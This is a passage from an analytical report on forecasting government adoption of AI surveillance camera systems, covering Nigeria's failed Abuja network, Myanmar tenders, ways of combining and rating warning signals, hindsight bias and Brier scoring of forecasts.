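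The network then stood unused for years because it cost too much to run. Vandals stripped it and drivers knocked down the cameras. By 2016 the project had come to "next to nothing" (Fortune, 2016). In 2018 the government announced plans to revive it, but in October 2025 a member of the House of Representatives said the cameras in Abuja were still not working.

The early signs correctly indicated a purchase and an installation but were wrong about routine use. A running-cost budget would have been more informative than another loan document. When Kampala's police launched their national command centre, they had 522 operators in 83 monitoring centres, according to Privacy International, and a staff that large must appear on a payroll.

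Later records list the failed project as a success. In 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of surveillance in 11 African countries, which Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* summarises. Africa Defense Forum's *Invasive surveillance tech violates Africans' freedoms* (2026) reported from the study that Nigeria had topped the list of purchases "in 2025", with $470 million spent on 10,000 smart cameras. TechAfrica News (2026) connects the sum to the ZTE contract, which was then more than fifteen years old. The study found at least $2 billion of spending in total, almost a quarter of it on this one failed network. Anyone who used that list to check whether Chinese loans lead to working systems would wrongly count Nigeria as a case where they did.

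### Rating the signals

The table combines these cases with those from earlier sections. M marks a measured entry, and C marks one inferred from a few cases. Lead times end when a system is working, unless the entry gives another event.

| Signal | Stage observed | Typical lead time | Precision | Recall | Coverage of closed states | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairs | Offer (C) | Unknown | Low (C) | Unknown | Partial, as many guest lists are secret (C) | Easy (C) |
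| Vendor ties | Offer to purchase (C) | About 20 months to a contract (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Good for Chinese vendors, poor for others (C) | Easy (C) |
| Plans and budgets | Before purchase (C) | 1 to 2 years (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Good in mainland China, patchy elsewhere (C) | Easy (C) |
| Tenders | Shortly before purchase (C) | 4 to 12 months (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Good in mainland China, patchy elsewhere (C) | Easy, by buying directly (C) |
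| Export records | Around purchase (C) | None, as annual totals come out 7 months or more after the year ends (M) | Unknown | Unknown | Good for equipment, none for downloads (C) | Hard for the buyer, easier through a third country (C) |
| Unrest | Before or during purchase (C) | Up to 3 months, inside China (M) | At most about 25% for a year of high unrest (M) | Unknown | Partial, as it relies on news reports (C) | Hard (C) |
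| Scans | Installation (M) | 3 years after first purchase (M) | 100% for one vendor (M) | 58% for one vendor (M) | Good for spyware, none for offline models (C) | Hard for spyware, easy for offline models (C) |
| Leaks | Any, usually after purchase (C) | 2 to 6 years after the sale (C) | High (C) | Unknown | Unpredictable (C) | Hard once the files are out (C) |

Only seven of the 48 entries are measurements, and four of those come from the single test of scans against Hacking Team's files. The only estimate of precision or recall for a signal that appears before a contract is the rough one for unrest, which is limited to recorded deals with Chinese firms.

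The ratings for tenders need the most caution outside China. ARTICLE 19 searched 1,932 Myanmar tenders from 2020 and found 11 related to surveillance. Only one, the Mandalay challenge, mentions AI. Others are for "necessary equipment", and most ministries never publish the winner. Myanmar's rules require two newspaper notices for any purchase above 100 million kyats. Mandalay's original award to Huawei was worth about nineteen times that amount but had no notices.

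### Combining two signals

Forecasters usually have more than one piece of evidence, and they can combine signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In the invented example from the start of this report, 12 of 60 countries are adopters, so the odds of adoption before any signal are 12 to 48, or 0.25. A delegation at a police fair has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a tender has one of 12. For a country with both signals, the odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 12 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

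Multiplying is valid only if the two signals are independent within each group. Among adopters, those that issue tenders must be no more likely than the rest to attend fairs, and the same must hold among the other countries. This is often false. Suppose every country that issues a tender also sends a delegation, because the officers who write the tender go to the fair to see what is on sale. The delegation then adds no information about a country with a tender, and the probability stays at 75%.

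| What a country shows | If the signals are independent | If every country with a tender also attends |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.5 of 5.5 adopt = 82% | 6 of 8 = 75% |
| Tender only | 1.5 of 2.5 = 60% | No such country |
| Delegation only | 4.5 of 27.5 = 16% | 3 of 25 = 12% |
| Neither | 1.5 of 24.5 = 6% | 3 of 27 = 11% |

Fractions of a country are averages. Both columns have the same totals: 12 adopters, 33 delegations and 8 tenders. A researcher who knows only those totals can't tell which column is right. To find out, the researcher has to record the two signals together for each country.

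The gap between 82% and 75% is small, but it grows quickly with more than two signals. In 2019, Mandalay had four reports of the same unsigned deal: a trade fair announcement in March, a state media report in May, a long newspaper article in the summer and a broadcaster's story in October. If such an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2, counting it once raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%, while counting it four times raises them to 16:4, or 80%.

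The usual error in this field is counting the same evidence more than once, because most of it comes from a short chain of events reported by few sources. Officers visit a vendor, a minister announces a plan, the budget includes it and a tender follows. Each step makes the next more likely, whether or not the project ever works. Reporters and researchers then repeat the same announcement, often without citing the source.

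Additional evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about the horses. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose steadily.

One precaution is to check how much more common each new signal is among adopters than among non-adopters, looking only at cases that have already shown the earlier signals. Without the data to do this, it is safer to group the evidence by origin and count only the strongest item in each group. A vendor's press release, its stand at a fair and a newspaper interview with its salesperson would count as one item. A tender from the buyer would be a second and protests in the capital a third, although protests and tenders may also overlap if governments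 issue more tenders during unrest.

### Why past cases flatter the signals

This section includes Uganda and Myanmar because their systems exist. Once a purchase is known, almost any earlier contact with China looks like a warning, and nobody counts the cases where a Chinese embassy gave motorcycles to a police force that then bought no cameras. Roberta Wohlstetter described the same problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack. The relevant signals were easy to pick out afterwards, but beforehand they were mixed in with a mass of information that pointed elsewhere.

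In the invented figures, 9 of the 12 adopters sent delegations and 6 issued tenders, so a study of adopters alone would rate fairs as the better signal. It would miss that half of the other 48 countries also went to the fair. The African study has the same limitation, because all 11 of its countries have surveillance systems. It can describe how those governments paid and what they did next, but it can't show that Chinese loans distinguish buyers from other countries.

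The way researchers search can create a second bias. CSIS found some of Huawei's safe-city agreements by looking through the websites of places that had attended the company's "Safe City" conferences. Anyone who used the resulting list to test whether attendance predicts a purchase would overestimate the link, because CSIS looked harder at the places that attended.

Evidence that becomes public late causes a different problem. ARTICLE 19's tenders date from 2020 but came from leaked files, and AidData added the embassy gifts to its database long after the ceremonies. The Nigerian finance ministry's account of the loan, paid in ten instalments from 2011 to 2013, became public after a court ruling in May 2023, according to ITEdgeNews' *SERAP demands full disclosure of $460m Abuja CCTV project beneficiaries*. A historical test that uses these documents at their original dates gives the forecaster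 information that the public did not have at the time. A researcher can avoid this by recording both the original date of each item and the date it became public, and using only what was public on the day of the imagined forecast. Archived web pages can help establish when an item became public.

A country's outcome can also change over time. Nigeria would have counted as an adopter in 2013 and a failure in 2016, and a careless reading of the 2026 study would make it an adopter again. The African total is a minimum, since Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) notes that two of the 11 countries gave no figures and the other nine gave incomplete accounts. Some apparent false alarms will turn out to involve purchases that nobody had yet found.

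Finally, governments and companies may act differently if they know outsiders are watching. An agency can buy directly, word its tender vaguely or go through a local company. Myanmar's ministries did all three, though there is no evidence that they did so because of researchers. A signal that many people follow therefore probably loses value over time. Signals that are hard to fake or hide, such as the staff needed to run a control room, should last longer than the wording of a notice, where a ministry can easily leave out the word "face".

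Publicity can also delay or stop a purchase. The Mandalay government had expected to sign its contract in June 2019, but criticism of Huawei led it to revise the draft that month, and the review lasted almost a year. A forecaster who had predicted a contract in 2019 would have been wrong partly because of that criticism. If campaigners stop a purchase, the scorecard will show a false alarm. The record should therefore note any public campaign so that later readers can set such cases apart.

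### Setting a threshold

Military warning analysts have dealt with similar problems for decades. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for US intelligence, recommended in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that analysts list in advance the steps a country would take before going to war, then watch for them. This limits hindsight bias, because nobody can add a sign to the list after the cameras arrive. The list also shows which expected steps are missing. For a camera network, it might include a named site for the control room, a budget for operators and a tender for maintenance.

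The probability of adoption that justifies acting depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed case. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed case, acting makes sense when the probability is higher than F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a case is three times as bad as wasting a few days searching through tenders, the threshold for searching is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. In the invented example, a delegation at the fair raises the probability to 27%, which is just enough to justify the search. If wrongly naming a police force in public does twice as much harm as staying silent about a real purchase, the threshold for an accusation is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. A tender raises the probability to 75%, which is enough. But if only 5% of countries adopt, the same tender raises it to only 39%, and the researcher should keep looking before publishing anything.

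Campaigners, journalists and export officials will judge the seriousness of each kind of error differently, but it is better to argue about that openly than to let it affect the probability. Otherwise, an analyst who fears missing a case may call a 30% chance "likely", and readers won't be able to separate the estimate from the worry. Sherman Kent, who helped to found US intelligence analysis, learned how vague such words are when he asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

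### Keeping score

Forecasters can't learn whether a signal works unless they write down numerical forecasts and check them against what happened. Philip Tetlock did this for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. This is a good reason to compare a surveillance expert's forecasts with the base rate before trusting that expert's reading of a memorandum.

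Later work is more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found that short training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. But those analysts had secret information, and many of their questions may have been easier than predicting whether a closed state will buy a particular kind of software.

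The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each country's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the country adopted and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. These are the scores for the 60 invented countries.

| Forecasting rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.200 |
| 20% for every country | 0.160 |
| 27% if it sent a delegation, 11% if not | 0.154 |
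| 75% if it issued a tender, 12% if not | 0.113 |

Always forecasting "no" is right about 80% of countries but gets the worst score, because it never gives a warning. Watching fairs barely improves on the base rate, while watching tenders improves on it by about 30%. The last two rules would do somewhat worse on new countries, because their percentages come from the same 60 countries used to score them in the table.

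Double counting also worsens a forecaster's score. If the true chance of adoption after an announcement like Mandalay's is 33%, a forecaster who gives that probability will average 0.22 on such cases. One who counts the same news four times and arrives at 80% will average 0.44, far worse than one who ignores the announcement and stays at 20%.

Each forecast needs a deadline, a stage and a rule for settling it, as in "Police in Abuja will be monitoring live video from at least 500 cameras on 31 December 2028, according to an official statement, an audit or two independent reporters." "Nigeria will adopt AI surveillance" is too vague, because it could be judged true or false on the evidence above. The rule about sources matters because a single press report can be wrong, as the October 2019 report about Mandalay's contract was.

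Some forecasts about closed states will remain unsettled. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 such countries a 30% chance each of adopting AI for policing or internal security. By the deadline, 4 have clearly adopted it, 10 clearly have not, and nobody knows about the other 6. The true rate is 20% if none of the 6 adopted it and 50% if all of them did. The forecaster should publish both figures, because dropping the 6 would give a rate of 29% and make the forecast look almost perfect.
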